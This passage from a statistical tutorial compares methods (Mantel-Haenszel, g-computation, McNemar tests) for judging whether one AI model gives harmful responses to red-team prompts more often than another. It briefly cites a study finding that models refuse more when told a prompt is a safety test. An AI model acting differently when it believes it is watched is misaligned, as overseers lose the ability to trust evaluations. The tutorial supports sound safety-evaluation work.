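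Qiu and colleagues recommend using the same estimate and variance for both the p-value and the confidence interval, so that the two can't conflict. They reviewed nine recent papers in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that used the Mantel-Haenszel test, and only two stated in the main text how they calculated their estimates and intervals.

### Score intervals and exact tests

Score intervals come from inverting a test, as exact intervals do, but they use a normal approximation with a standard error recalculated for each candidate difference. Bernhard Klingenberg's 2014 interval does this with Sato's variance. SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* gives formulas for it and for a "summary score" interval, which calculates a separate score interval in each category and gives more weight to the categories with narrower ones. The results for the invented evaluation are:

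| Method | Estimate (points) | 95% interval (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Wald, no strata | 11.7 | 1.6 to 21.8 | 0.024 |
| Mantel-Haenszel, Greenland-Robins | 11.7 | 2.0 to 21.3 | 0.018 |
| Mantel-Haenszel, Sato | 11.7 | 1.9 to 21.5 | 0.020 |
| Mantel-Haenszel, modified | 11.7 | 1.8 to 21.6 | 0.021 |
| Klingenberg | 11.7 | 1.5 to 21.1 | 0.025 |
| Summary score | 10.9 | −0.6 to 22.5 | 0.063 |

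Only the summary score method shows no significant difference. It gives more weight to categories 2 and 3, where failures are rare, intervals are narrower and the gap between the models is smaller.

An exact stratified test lists every way the failures in each category could divide between the models and multiplies the hypergeometric probabilities across categories. With category totals of 8, 2 and 1 failures, the probability that A has at least 9 of the 11 is 0.0232, and doubling it gives a two-sided p-value of 0.046. This is below the conventional 0.05 threshold, whereas Fisher's test without strata gave 0.053.

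*Exact, Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies of Contingency Tables* (2025) derives exact distributions for a broader family of stratified tests with yes/no outcomes. Random shuffling can approximate an exact test when there are too many combinations to list. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) used 50,000 shuffles with fixed totals for tables with very small or zero counts. The unconditional test can also be stratified, but this requires searching for the worst case over a separate unknown failure rate in each category.

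### Categories with no failures

Current models often refuse every prompt in a category. OpenAI calls its standard disallowed-content test relatively saturated because its recent models perform almost perfectly on it. Small categories are especially likely to have no failures. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the seven models' attack success rates on the 11 mental-harm prompts ranged from 0% to 6.4%.

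Suppose the invented evaluation gains a fourth category of 20 prompts on which neither model fails. The Mantel-Haenszel test and the exact stratified test give the same results as before, because the new category adds nothing to the observed-minus-expected sum or its variance. (If neither model fails in any category, the Mantel-Haenszel statistic is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.) The estimated risk difference falls from 11.7 to 8.8 points, which is correct for an average over 80 prompts. Its Greenland-Robins standard error shrinks in the same proportion, so the p-value for the risk difference remains 0.018.

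Methods that weight categories by their precision behave differently. With the plug-in variance, the new category has zero variance and receives infinite weight. The summary score method avoids this, but it still gives the new category the most weight because that category has the narrowest score interval. The estimate falls to 7.3 points and the p-value doubles to about 0.13. An evaluator could make a significant difference disappear just by adding easy prompts, so Mantel-Haenszel weights are a better choice for red-team sets.

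When one model has no failures in a category and the other has some, as happens with B in categories 2 and 3, the Greenland-Robins formula assigns the model without failures zero variance, a weakness it shares with the Wald test. Klingenberg's interval and the exact test don't rely on that estimate, which is a good reason to report one of them as well.

### When one model is safer on fraud and the other on weapons

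Pooling can hide large differences that run in opposite directions. Suppose model A fails on 6 of 20 fraud prompts and 1 of 20 weapons prompts, while model B fails on 1 of the fraud prompts and 6 of the weapons prompts. A has 2.5 more failures than expected on fraud and 2.5 fewer on weapons, so the Mantel-Haenszel statistic is zero. The models have the same overall failure rate, but a developer deciding which one to release would need to know about both gaps.

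Published results show that two models can compare differently within a harm category than they do overall. In OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, o3 and o1 both gave safe responses to 92% of a set of difficult harmful requests. But o1 did better on threatening hate content (91% against 82%), and o3 did better on instructions for self-harm (100% against 85%). Franco (2026) found in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* that Claude Opus 4.8 failed less often than Claude Fable 5.1 overall (5.76% against 8.19%) but more often on child safety (10.78% against 5.02%).

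A test of homogeneity checks whether the differences vary between categories more than chance would explain. A simple version takes the squared deviation of each category's difference from the precision-weighted average, divides it by the variance of that category's difference, and adds up the results. In the fraud and weapons example, this gives a p-value of about 0.002, even though neither category alone has a significant difference under Fisher's test (p = 0.09 in each). In the Mistral comparison, it gives about 0.009 when we leave out the category with no failures. The subordinate version's 20 extra failures are the net result of 15 more in cybercrime, 6 more in illegal activities and 1 fewer in harassment.

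These tests have low power on small sets. Suppose A's true failure rate is 20% on fraud and 10% on weapons, and B's rates are the reverse. With 20 prompts in each category, the homogeneity test would detect this reversal only about 24% of the time, and reaching 80% power would take nearly 100 prompts per category. On the invented data the test gives p = 0.49, which is very weak evidence that A's disadvantage is the same in every category.

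This makes it risky to choose the analysis based on the test. *Effect of a preliminary test of homogeneity of stratum-specific odds ratios* (2011) describes a common two-stage procedure in which analysts pool the strata if the test finds no significant variation and otherwise report separate results. If the test has low power, analysts following this procedure would usually pool even when a reversal exists. It is better to report the pooled result and the counts for every category, whatever the test result.

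Whether the difference between the models varies by category also depends on the scale used to measure it. If A has the same odds ratio in every category, its risk difference will be larger where failures are more common. Risk differences of 20, 10 and 5 percentage points could therefore all correspond to the same odds ratio, so an evaluator should choose the scale before testing for variation.

### Testing each category separately

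Developers often want to know which categories are worse, but if two models were equally safe, 11 independent tests at the 5% level would still give at least one false alarm 43% of the time.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives with more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on until a comparison fails. *SafeStart* (2026) applied Holm's method to 21 planned tests, covering seven models and three ways of framing the requests, and labelled nearly all its other tests exploratory.

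*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* doesn't correct its category p-values for multiple comparisons. In the comparison of the virtuous and subordinate versions, the smallest p-value is 0.003, for cybercrime. Holm's correction for six categories raises it to about 0.016, so the difference remains significant within that comparison. The next smallest, for illegal activities, rises from 0.062 to 0.31.

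With few prompts per category, the Bonferroni correction leaves little power. Maple and colleagues' design has 24 prompts in each of 11 categories, so the corrected threshold would be 0.0045. If one model never failed in a category, the other would have to fail on at least 8 of the 24 prompts for Fisher's test to reach that threshold. In the invented evaluation, the smallest of the three Fisher p-values is 0.24, so no category is significant even before correction. The pooled tests detect a difference because the same model fails more often in all three categories.

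For most small evaluations, a sensible plan is to name one pooled test in advance and treat the category comparisons as exploratory, as *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* treats comparisons with small denominators. If one category, such as biological weapons, could affect a release decision by itself, the evaluator should plan a separate test for it and write enough prompts to give that test reasonable power.

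### Weighting by prompt count or by severity

Mantel-Haenszel weighting gives more weight to categories with more prompts, although the number of prompts is often arbitrary. Maple and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same number of prompts in every category. In the Mistral comparison, the categories range from 22 to 67 prompts. Weighting them equally would reduce the difference between the two versions from 6.7 to 4.6 points, mainly because cybercrime, the largest category, would get less weight.

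An evaluator may want to give dangerous categories more weight, because help with a nerve agent is far worse than an insulting message. Neither prompt counts nor equal weights reflect this difference in potential harm. The formulas above still work if we replace w_k with weights chosen in advance. The estimate is then a severity-weighted failure rate, which may be closer to what a decision-maker cares about.

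Weighting categories by severity can make the estimate much less precise. If category 3 in the invented evaluation counted ten times as much as each of the others, the estimated difference would be 6.7 points, with an interval from −1.6 to 14.9 and a p-value of 0.11. The result would depend mostly on A's single failure in that category. Models often fail least in severe categories, so severity weights tend to emphasize the categories with the fewest observed failures.

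Category weights also ignore differences in severity within a category. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) instead grades each harmful response as low, medium or high severity, and accounts for disclaimers and agreement between judges. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, grades the actions of AI agents on a seven-level scale. In one case, the attack success rate against a defence was zero, but the defence still allowed a leak to another party. Such scores are less common than attack success rates. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, of which 66 reported an attack success rate and 21 a harmfulness score.

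An evaluator who uses severity weights should fix them before seeing the results and also report the unweighted difference, because the choice of weights can change which model looks safer. In Franco's results, for example, enough weight on child safety would reverse the overall order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1.

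## The case for g-computation with a robust variance

Stratification works well with one grouping variable, but it becomes impractical when prompts differ in several ways. Anthropic's single-turn test covers 16 policy areas and seven languages, which would make 112 strata, and adding attack type would multiply that number. On a small set, most strata would be nearly empty. A logistic regression with effects for policy area, language and AI model needs only 23 coefficients. It can also include prompt length as a number, without dividing the prompts into short and long.

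G-computation turns the predictions of such a regression into a risk difference. Schnuerch and colleagues argue that its main value in small trials, more than the adjustment, is that the estimate, the test and the confidence interval all concern the same quantity. The test and the interval therefore can't conflict the way Fisher's test and the Wald interval do on the invented data.

Interest in the method grew after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended covariate adjustment in its 2023 guidance. According to Schnuerch and colleagues, the guidance favours methods that need about as few assumptions as a comparison without covariates. It also prioritises the average effect in a whole population over effects at particular covariate values. The FDA's 2021 draft had cited an older variance formula that assumes the regression is correct. *Improving Variance Estimation for Covariate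 Adjustment with Binary Outcomes* (Lee, Ocampo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FDA dropped this formula from the final version after other statisticians found that it tends to understate uncertainty.

### From regression to risk difference

The evaluator first fits a logistic regression with one row per response, so the invented evaluation has 120 rows. If p is the probability of failure, the regression is

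log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁ × (1 for model A, 0 for model B) + effects of the prompt's characteristics

The characteristics must describe the prompt, as baseline covariates describe the patient. Response length doesn't qualify because it depends on which model is answering. The evaluator then uses the fitted regression to predict every prompt's failure probability under A and under B, averages each set of predictions, and subtracts B's average from A's.

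With harm category as the only characteristic, the invented data give these results:

| Harm category | A predicted | A observed | B predicted | B observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 32.3% | 30% | 7.7% | 10% |
| Category 2 | 8.4% | 10% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Category 3 | 4.2% | 5% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Average | 15.0% | 15.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

This regression assumes that A's odds of failure exceed B's by the same factor in every category, so it predicts occasional failures by B in categories 2 and 3, where B had none. The category predictions are slightly off, but each model's average prediction matches its observed failure rate exactly, and the risk difference is still 11.7 points. Fitting a logistic regression by maximum likelihood makes the predicted failures for each model add up to its observed failures. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Score Test in G-computation for Covariate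 Adjustment*, explain that this property keeps the estimate accurate in large randomized trials even when the regression is completely wrong. When both models answer the same prompts, the property also makes the estimate equal the raw difference in failure rates.

Reporting the regression coefficient instead would change the quantity being estimated. The coefficient for the AI model corresponds to an odds ratio of 5.8 when the regression includes category and 5.1 when it doesn't, even though both AI models answered the same number of prompts in each category. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. Lee and colleagues object to reporting adjusted odds ratios for this reason, since each set of covariates defines a different quantity to estimate. The risk difference has the same meaning whichever covariates the evaluator includes.

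### What covariates can add

Zhang and colleagues reanalysed data on 367 participants from a trial of two schedules for tapering people off buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid dependence. Without covariates, the difference in opioid-free urine tests was 9.4 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 19.6. Adjusting for dose group barely changed this. Also adjusting for participants' urine results at the start of the trial gave a difference of 10.7 points, with an interval from 1.9 to 19.4, about 14% narrower than without covariates. In red-teaming, a comparable covariate might be whether an older model failed on the same prompt, which could predict failure better than harm category does.

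Covariate adjustment can lower a p-value without improving precision. Liu and Xi (2023), in *Covariate adjustment and estimation of difference in proportions in randomized clinical trials*, reanalysed a Peruvian study that showed anaemic students a video of a doctor recommending iron supplements. Adjustment lowered the p-value from 0.103 to 0.035 because the estimated reduction in anaemia rose from 21.1 to 27.4 percentage points. Liu and Xi attribute the lower p-value to narrower confidence intervals, but their published intervals are 50.8 points wide without adjustment and 51.0 points wide with it. When both models answer the same prompts, adjustment can't shift the estimate like this, so evaluators can hope only for a smaller standard error.

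Adjusting for covariates that barely predict failure can make the estimate less precise. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a yes/no covariate helped most when it was strongly related to the outcome and divided the participants about evenly. An attack type that appears in only a few prompts is therefore a poor candidate for adjustment unless its effect is very large.

### Variance from the delta method

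There are several ways to estimate the variance, and most of them leave the 11.7-point estimate unchanged. Miaomiao Ge and colleagues proposed the simplest in 2011. It uses the delta method, which approximates the variance of a calculated quantity from the variances of its inputs:

variance of d = gᵀ V g

Here d is the estimated risk difference, V is the covariance matrix of the regression coefficients, as reported by standard software, and g is the vector of derivatives of d with respect to those coefficients. The formula assumes that the regression is correct and treats the prompts' characteristics as fixed, so it accounts only for uncertainty in how the AI models respond to prompts with those characteristics.

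The calculation is easiest to follow with a saturated regression, which gives every combination of model and category its own failure probability. The predictions then equal the observed rates. For a group of n responses with failure rate p, the log odds of failure have variance 1/[n p(1 − p)]. A small change in the log odds changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying the variance by the square of that slope gives

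[p(1 − p)]² / [n p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)/n

which is the ordinary binomial variance. Averaging over three equally large categories gives

variance of d = (1/9) × (0.21 + 0.09 + 0.0475 + 0.09 + 0 + 0)/20 = 0.00243

The first three terms in the second bracket are A's and the last three are B's. The standard error is 4.9 points, exactly the same as the Greenland-Robins standard error for the stratified estimate. G-computation is therefore equivalent to stratification when harm category is the only covariate. It has an advantage only when the evaluator adds characteristics that stratification can't handle.

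### Robust variances

The first of Liu and Xi's two changes to the delta method is to replace V with a sandwich estimate, which uses the squared differences between outcomes and predictions instead of the regression's own p(1 − p). These differences, called residuals, tend to be too small because the regression is fitted to the same outcomes it predicts. Liu and Xi recommend the HC3 correction for small samples. It divides each residual by 1 − h, where h is the response's leverage, or its influence on its own prediction. In the saturated regression, every response is one of 20 in its group, so h is 1/20 and HC3 multiplies the unadjusted variance by 1/0.95², an increase of about 11%. The milder HC2 correction multiplies it by 1/0.95, which reproduces Qiu and colleagues' modified Greenland-Robins variance.

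Second, Liu and Xi, like Qiu and colleagues, add a term for sampling prompts from a wider population. The term is the variance of the predicted differences (here 20, 10 and 5 points) divided by the number of responses. In this example, the standard error rounds to 5.2 points with or without it. In a trial each row is a different patient, but here each prompt appears in two rows, so dividing by the 60 prompts instead of the 120 responses would be more accurate. That would give a standard error of 5.3 points.

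Ting Ye and colleagues' 2023 variance starts from each response's influence on the estimate. When the two models give equal numbers of responses, this influence is

φ = ±2 × (y − p) + (p_A − p_B) − d

where y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, p is the prediction for the model that gave the response, and the sign is plus for A and minus for B. The p_A and p_B are the predictions for that prompt under each model. Averaging φ² over the n responses and dividing by n gives a variance. Ye and colleagues expand this variance into several parts and estimate the parts that depend only on covariates from both groups together. This makes the estimate more stable in a trial, where the groups contain different patients, but hardly matters when both models answer the same prompts. Their method doesn't require a correct regression, but it treats the fitted coefficients as if they were known exactly, which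 is a poor approximation when there are few failures. On the invented data, it gives a standard error of 5.0 points.

The bootstrap doesn't require a variance formula. The evaluator draws 120 responses at random with replacement from the original 120, refits the regression, recalculates the risk difference, and repeats this many times. The standard deviation of these risk differences estimates the standard error, which here is also about 5.0 points. This method captures uncertainty in both the coefficients and the mix of prompts without assuming that the regression is correct. But Lee and colleagues point out that some refits can fail when harmful responses are rare, and that discarding those refits distorts the result. The estimate also changes slightly each time the bootstrap is run.

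### Leaving out one response at a time

Lee and colleagues propose a variance for small samples and rare outcomes. They keep the formula for φ but take the predictions for each response from a regression fitted without it. This stops a response from pulling its own prediction towards itself, so the residuals are more realistic.

For example, A failed once in 20 attempts in category 3. The regression fitted to all 120 responses predicts a 5% failure rate for that group, so the residual for the failure is 0.95. When the regression is refitted without that response, the prediction is zero and the residual is 1. Repeating this for every response raises the standard error only slightly, from 4.96 to 5.09 points, because the saturated regression has six coefficients and each group has 20 responses.

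The correction matters more when the regression has many coefficients and few failures to estimate them from. One of Lee and colleagues' simulated trials fits a regression with eight coefficients to 250 patients, with only about six expected events. The leave-one-out variance brings the false-positive rate in that trial much closer to 5%. The correction changes only the variance, not the estimated risk difference. Unlike the bootstrap, it also gives the same answer every time, which helps when two people need to reproduce an analysis exactly.

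### The score test

Zhang and colleagues keep any of these variances but change the test. If v is the estimated variance of d, the square of the usual Wald statistic is W = d²/v. For the hypothesis of no difference, their score statistic is

Q = d² / (v + d²/n)

where n is the total number of responses. The extra term appears because the score test measures the responses' variability around the hypothesized difference of zero, instead of around the estimate. Dividing the top and bottom by v gives

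Q = W / (1 + W/n)

The score statistic Q is smaller than W unless both are zero, and the reduction is largest when W is large relative to the sample size. In the invented evaluation, W is 5.53 when v is the average of φ² divided by n. Q is then 5.53/(1 + 5.53/120), or 5.28, and the p-value rises from 0.019 to 0.022.

The effect is greater in the earlier example, where A fails on 4 of 10 prompts and B on none. There W is 6.67 and n is 20, so Q is 5.00 and the one-sided p-value rises from 0.005 to 0.013. Without covariates, and with equal numbers of responses from each model, Q is the square of the standardized difference that many exact tests use to order outcomes. The p-value of 0.013 is lower than the exact test's 0.021 because Q relies on a normal approximation.

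Inverting the score test gives a closed-form confidence interval. It replaces the Wald interval's multiplier of 1.96 with √[3.84/(1 − 3.84/n)], which is 1.99 for n = 120 responses and 2.18 for n = 20.

### Model B's categories without failures

None of these methods solves the problem of zero counts, which affects the delta method as well as the Wald and Greenland-Robins formulas. Categories 2 and 3, where B never failed, add nothing to B's part of the variance. But a model with a true failure rate of 10% would have a 12% chance of passing all 20 prompts, so B's rate in these categories is far from certain.

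HC3 doesn't help where all 20 of B's responses are harmless, because B's residuals are zero and dividing them by 0.95 leaves them at zero. Removing one response leaves 19 harmless ones, so the leave-one-out prediction is also zero. Bootstrap samples of these responses can't include a harmful one either. The score test adds a term to the total variance, but that term depends only on the overall difference and the number of responses.

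Zero counts like these cause separation, which means that some combination of predictors perfectly predicts the outcome for some or all of the data. Making the log odds of failure more negative always improves the saturated regression's fit to B's results in category 2, so the best value is minus infinity. Software usually stops at a large negative number and may report that the fit succeeded. In Schnuerch and colleagues' simulations, the software reported failure in only 0.0036% of runs, but separation occurred in more than 30% of runs in some settings with 30 or 60 patients. An evaluator should therefore check for separation directly, for example with R's detectseparation package.

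Liu and Xi remove covariates one at a time until the fit converges. The simpler regression used for the first table has no separation, because it uses data from category 1 to estimate B's rates in the other two. Schnuerch and colleagues found that separation caused by covariates did little harm to g-computation in their simulations, so they kept those runs. Separation caused by the treatment is more serious, and removing covariates can't fix it. This happens in red-teaming when a model fails on every prompt or on none.

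### Firth's penalty

David Firth's 1993 correction guarantees finite coefficients by adding a penalty to the likelihood. In the saturated regression, the penalty has the same effect as adding half a harmful response and half a harmless one to each group. B's predicted rate in categories 2 and 3 is then 0.5/21, or 2.4%, instead of zero.

The penalty also pulls every prediction towards 50%. A's average predicted failure rate rises from 15.0% to 16.7% and B's from 3.3% to 5.6%, so the difference shrinks to 11.1 points. Schnuerch and colleagues therefore use a version with an intercept correction, which shifts the log odds of all predictions by the same amount until their average matches the observed failure rate for both models combined. On the invented data, the corrected averages are 13.9% for A and 4.5% for B.

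The intercept correction fixes the combined rate but lowers the risk difference further, to 9.4 points, so it makes the comparison worse here. Applying the delta method to the corrected predictions gives a p-value of 0.063. The saturated regression is a hard test for the penalty because it fits six coefficients to data with only 11 failures, but an evaluator might well face similar numbers.

*Bias reduction in g-computation for covariate adjustment in randomized clinical trials* (Zhang, Liu and Chu, 2025) shows that this shrinkage persists even when the regression is correct, and proposes a way to remove most of it. The method fits the regression with Firth's penalty, then subtracts an estimate of the penalty's effect from the coefficients. For each treatment, it uses the actual outcomes of the patients who received that treatment and predictions only for the others. In the variance, it multiplies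 each residual by 1 + h, which is close to HC3's division by 1 − h when the leverage h is small.

This gives average failure rates of 15.1% for A and 3.6% for B, a difference of 11.4 points. B's predicted rate in the two categories without failures is 0.9%, which is more plausible than zero and doesn't distort the comparison much. The results for the saturated regression are:

| Method | Estimate (points) | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) | p-value |
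|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta method (Ge) | 11.7 | 4.9 | 2.0 to 21.3 | 0.018 |
| Ye | 11.7 | 5.0 | 1.9 to 21.5 | 0.020 |
| Leave-one-out (Lee) | 11.7 | 5.1 | 1.7 to 21.6 | 0.022 |
| Score test (Zhang) | 11.7 | 5.0 | 1.8 to 21.6 | 0.022 |
| Sandwich with HC3 (Liu and Xi) | 11.7 | 5.2 | 1.4 to 21.9 | 0.025 |
| Firth with intercept correction | 9.4 | 5.0 | −0.5 to 19.3 | 0.063 |
| Firth with bias reduction | 11.4 | 5.2 | 1.2 to 21.7 | 0.029 |

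The choice of variance matters little here. The difference is significant with every method except the intercept-corrected Firth method, which has about the same standard error as the others but a shrunken estimate.

The bias-reduction paper also shows how much of an apparent gain in precision can be an artefact. Zhang and colleagues used the buprenorphine trial again, this time with all 516 participants and seven covariates, and fitted a separate 12-coefficient regression for each group. With the standard variance formula, adjustment seemed to reduce the variance by 16.6% compared with an unadjusted analysis, but with the small-sample correction the reduction was 7.6%. In a subgroup of 48 participants, even one covariate caused separation. The bias-reduced method allowed adjustment there and lowered the variance by 8.4%.

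### Choosing a regression for a small prompt set

The number of characteristics a regression can include depends more on the number of failures than on the number of prompts. If the invented evaluation also recorded four languages, three attack types and prompt length, a regression with these characteristics and harm category would have 10 coefficients for 11 failures. That is close to the ratio at which Lee and colleagues expect a regression to reproduce chance features of the data. An evaluator with so few failures should choose in advance one or two characteristics that are likely to predict failure strongly.

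*On the use of G-computation in small randomized controlled trials* (2026) examines more automatic approaches for trials with many covariates. One uses the LASSO, which sets weak coefficients to zero, to choose the covariates before refitting the regression. Another, cross-fitting, splits the data into five parts and predicts the outcomes in each part from a regression fitted to the other four. With 11 failures, each part would contain about two. Lee and colleagues warn that splitting small samples can make regressions fail to converge.

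For a set like the invented one, a simple regression with Liu and Xi's variance is a reasonable default for g-computation, and existing R packages can calculate it. If one model never fails, the bias-reduced Firth method is better. But g-computation was designed for trials in which each patient receives only one treatment, so the outcome under the other has to be predicted. When both models answer the same prompts, the evaluator observes both outcomes and doesn't need to predict either.

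## The case for treating each prompt as a matched pair

Supporters of paired analysis, including Miller, argue that methods for two independent groups assume the wrong design when both models answer every prompt. The closest medical counterpart is a crossover trial, in which each patient receives both treatments in turn. Prompts suit this design better than patients do because one model's answer does not change the prompt for the other.

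Some AI researchers already analyze their results this way. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave four models 199 harmful prompts in six languages, with and without a note announcing a safety test. They compared each model's two answers to the same prompt. The note raised the refusal rate in all 24 combinations of model and language, and the increase was significant in 23. The same arithmetic works for comparing two models' answers to the same prompt. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) pairs the answers of two language models on a Yiddish benchmark to control for the difficulty of each item.

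### Why the three estimates coincide

Pairing doesn't change the estimated difference. The Mantel-Haenszel and g-computation estimates already equal the raw difference when both models get the same prompts, and each equality has a short proof.

In the Mantel-Haenszel estimate, a category with n_k shared prompts has a weight of n_k/2. If A fails on x_k of those prompts and B on y_k, the weighted average is

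d = Σ (n_k/2) × (x_k − y_k)/n_k / Σ (n_k/2) = Σ (x_k − y_k) / n

where n is the total number of prompts. The n_k cancels in every category, so the result is the raw difference however the evaluator divides up the prompts.

For g-computation, the proof uses the equations that a logistic regression solves. Maximum likelihood picks the coefficients at which the slope of the log-likelihood is zero in every direction. For the intercept and for the coefficient that distinguishes A from B, this requires

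Σ (y − p) = 0 over all responses

Σ (y − p) = 0 over A's responses

where y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and p is the predicted probability. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the same result for B. Each model's predicted failures therefore add up to its actual failures.

In a trial, that would not determine the estimate, because g-computation also predicts outcomes under A for the patients who received B, and those patients may be older or sicker. Here, both models answered all 60 prompts, so each model's average prediction must equal its observed failure rate. This holds for any set of prompt characteristics, even if the regression is badly wrong. It does not hold if the evaluator adds a penalty to the likelihood, which is why the Firth methods gave 9.4 and 11.4 points.

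With no chance imbalance to adjust away either, only the standard error remains in dispute.

### The standard error from discordant prompts

For each prompt, let D be A's result minus B's, counting a failure as 1 and a harmless response as 0. D is 1 when only A fails, −1 when only B fails, and 0 when the models agree. If f is the number of prompts on which only A fails and g the number on which only B fails, the average of D is (f − g)/n, which is the risk difference again. The average of D² is (f + g)/n, because every discordant prompt contributes 1. The variance of D is the average of D² minus the square of the average, and dividing by n gives the variance of the estimate:

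variance of d = [ f + g − (f − g)²/n ] / n²

The invented evaluation has f = 7 and g = 0, so the variance is (7 − 49/60)/3,600, or 0.00172, and the standard error is 4.1 points, compared with 5.2 from the ordinary formula. (Miller's version divides by n − 1 at one step and gives 4.2.) Dividing the 11.7-point difference by the 4.1-point standard error, using unrounded values, gives z = 2.82 and a p-value of 0.005, compared with 0.024 from the ordinary Wald test.

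The two formulas differ by a covariance:

paired variance = unpaired variance − 2 × Cov(A, B)/n

The covariance is positive when the two models tend to fail on the same prompts. Both of B's failures are on prompts that A also fails, so the correlation between the models' results is 0.44, the highest possible when one model fails on 9 of 60 prompts and the other on 2. Pairing cuts the variance by 35%. An evaluator using separate prompts for each model would need about 93 per model to get the same variance.

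Stratification and g-computation can also account for differences in prompt difficulty, but only through characteristics that the evaluator recorded. Pairing also covers unrecorded characteristics, such as an odd phrasing that both models handle badly. Once the analysis is paired, calculating the variance of D within each harm category lowers the standard error only from 4.14 to 4.07 points.

### McNemar's test and its two other derivations

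In 1947, Quinn McNemar published the standard test for paired yes/no data. If the models have equal failure rates, a discordant prompt is as likely to be one that only A fails as one that only B fails, because prompts that defeat both add equally to each model's total. The test statistic is

z = (f − g) / √(f + g)

For the invented data, z is 7/√7, or 2.65, and p is 0.008. This p-value is slightly higher than the 0.005 above because the test calculates the standard error as if the true difference were zero, which gives 4.4 points.

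The 53 prompts on which the models agree affect the size of the difference but not this p-value. Seven discordant prompts out of 6,000, all against A, would give the same p-value as seven out of 60, but the difference would be 0.12 percentage points instead of 11.7. An evaluator should therefore report the risk difference alongside the test.

McNemar's test is also a Mantel-Haenszel test in which every prompt is its own stratum. Such a stratum has two responses, one from each model. If both or neither are harmful, A's observed failures equal its expected failures and the variance is zero. If exactly one is harmful, A's expected number of failures is 1/2 and the variance is 1/4. The sum of observed minus expected failures is therefore (f − g)/2 and the total variance is (f + g)/4. Squaring the first and dividing by the second gives

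(f − g)² / (f + g)

which is McNemar's z squared. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, note the same identity. On the invented data the statistic is 7.0, up from 5.15 when the strata were harm categories.

The risk difference can also be stratified by prompt. With one response per model in each stratum, Sato's variance is the only one of the three earlier formulas that works, and it equals the paired variance above.

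G-computation leads to the same place if its robust variance treats a prompt's two responses as one cluster. In Ye and colleagues' robust variance, averaging the influence φ of a prompt's two responses gives

(y_A − p_A) − (y_B − p_B) + (p_A − p_B) − d = (y_A − y_B) − d = D − d

The predictions all cancel, so averaging the squares of D − d over the 60 prompts and dividing by 60 gives 0.00172 again, whatever regression the evaluator fitted. That is a standard error of about 4.1 points. The standard errors in the previous section were larger, at about 5 points, because they treated the 120 responses as independent.

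Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values*, tested a regression of this kind in simulations. They fitted a logistic model, clustered the sandwich variance by patient and converted the result to a risk difference. When every pair was complete, the regression had similar power and interval widths to the standard paired method. The three schools therefore largely agree once the Mantel-Haenszel and g-computation analyses account for which responses share a prompt.

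### Exact, mid-p and unconditional versions

McNemar's z relies on a normal approximation, which seems doubtful with seven discordant prompts. The exact version treats each discordant prompt as a fair coin toss. The probability that all seven go against A is 1/128, and doubling it gives a two-sided p-value of 0.016.

Like Fisher's test, the exact McNemar test fixes a total, in this case the number of discordant prompts, and it is conservative for the same reason. With m discordant prompts, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2^m, which occurs when the same model gives the harmful response on all of them. This is 0.0625 for five prompts and 0.031 for six, so an evaluation with fewer than six discordant prompts cannot reach the 5% level.

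The mid-p version gives 0.008 for the invented data and can reach significance with five discordant prompts.

Suissa and Shuster also published an unconditional test for matched pairs in 1991. It orders outcomes by McNemar's z and takes the largest p-value over the possible values of the unknown probability that a prompt is discordant. For the invented data, the two-sided p-value is about 0.008.

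All these p-values depend on how many prompts both models failed, a number that summary tables usually omit. In the table, the totals stay at 9 failures for A and 2 for B, and only the overlap changes.

| Prompts both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | Standard error (points) | Exact p | Mid-p | McNemar z, p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 4.1 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 4.8 | 0.039 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
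| 0 | 9 | 2 | 5.3 | 0.065 | 0.039 | 0.035 |

If no prompt makes both models fail, the exact test no longer finds a significant difference. The models' results are then negatively correlated, so the unpaired standard error is slightly smaller than the paired one and understates the uncertainty.

Fay (2020), in *Exact McNemar's Test and Matching Confidence Intervals*, uses the counts in the last row as an example. For these counts, R's standard function, mcnemar.test, returns a p-value of 0.070 with its default continuity correction and 0.035 without it.

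Fagerland and colleagues calculated the Type I error rates of these tests in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and a 5% significance level. The exact test averaged 2.0%, and only 0.9% with 30 pairs or fewer. The mid-p test averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%, although its construction doesn't guarantee this. The unconditional test averaged 3.7%. McNemar's z had the average closest to 5%, at 4.3%, but it exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, with a maximum of 5.4%. Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever using the exact test or the continuity correction.

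Not all AI evaluations follow that advice. *MameLoshnLM* uses the exact test, as does *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents act only within their authorization. The exact test is still defensible when an evaluator wants simple arithmetic and a guaranteed limit on the false-alarm rate. For most comparisons of two models, the mid-p test is a better default because it detects more real differences and did not produce excess false alarms.

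*SudoBench* also notes that the exact test allows any relationship between a prompt's two results but assumes that results for different prompts are independent. That assumption is doubtful for the paraphrases in the invented evaluation.

### Intervals for a paired difference

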